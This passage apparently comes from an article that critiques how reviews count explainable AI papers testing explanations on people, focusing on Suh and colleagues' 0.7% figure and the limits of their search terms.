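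Half of the papers (21) reported that explanations had a positive effect, and only one reported a result that was neither positive nor mixed. Babakov and colleagues note that papers without statistical tests were more likely to report a positive effect (15 of 28, or 54%) than papers with them (6 of 13, or 46%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

Registering a plan commits researchers to their questions and analysis before they see the results. Publishing the materials lets other people check the answer key or repeat the test with new cases. Dinu and colleagues published their data, code and models. *Dataset resulting from the user study on comprehensibility of explainable AI algorithms* (2024) contains interview transcripts from 39 people in three user groups, with tags that link what people said to the charts they were looking at. Other researchers can search the transcripts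 for misreadings the original team did not consider.

### How many papers test explanations on people at all

Suh and colleagues found that only 128 of 18,254 explainable AI papers, or 0.7%, tested explanations on people. They first searched Scopus, a database of research papers, for titles or abstracts containing phrases such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning". A second search narrowed the results to 253 papers with phrases suggesting a test on people. The researchers read these, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 109 of the remaining 237 included no such test.

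The reading was careful, with three people scoring each paper, but the second search missed many studies. It required "human" or "user" to come shortly before one of a few words, such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list did not include "study", so an abstract that says "we ran a user study with 200 participants" would not match unless it also contained one of the other phrases. An abstract that says "we interviewed 12 doctors" would not match either. The abstract of the *Titanic* paper by Naqvi and colleagues, which appeared too late for the count, describes interviews with 23 data scientists without using "human" or "user", so the search would have counted it as an explainable AI paper with no test on people. The search would also miss papers that mention a user study only in the main text.

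Other reviews confirm that 128 is too low. Pičulin and colleagues collected 607 papers with user studies, nearly five times as many. Peters and Carman had already found 206 published by July 2022, and *How explainable AI affects human performance* found 52 publications on saliency maps alone. If all 607 papers were among the 18,254, they would make up 3.3% of them, but the two collections used different criteria and probably overlap only in part.

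The 0.7% share also depends on which papers are counted. The 18,254 papers include some that use explanations for scientific discovery, where a test on users may be unnecessary. Suh and colleagues cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five papers tested explanations on users. Moshkovitz and colleagues found 11%, which is also far above 0.7%.

Nora Smith, one of the researchers, told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that it was hard to write a single search that found the right papers without too many irrelevant ones. Reading a random sample of the papers that the second search rejected would have shown roughly how many it missed. For example, if 10 of 200 rejected papers included a test on people, the true share among all the rejected papers would probably be between 3% and 9%.

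Suh and colleagues point out that even if their search missed nine out of ten studies, only 7% of the papers would have tested explanations on people. So "fewer than 1%" is probably wrong, but their broader conclusion that most explainable AI papers include no such test is well supported.
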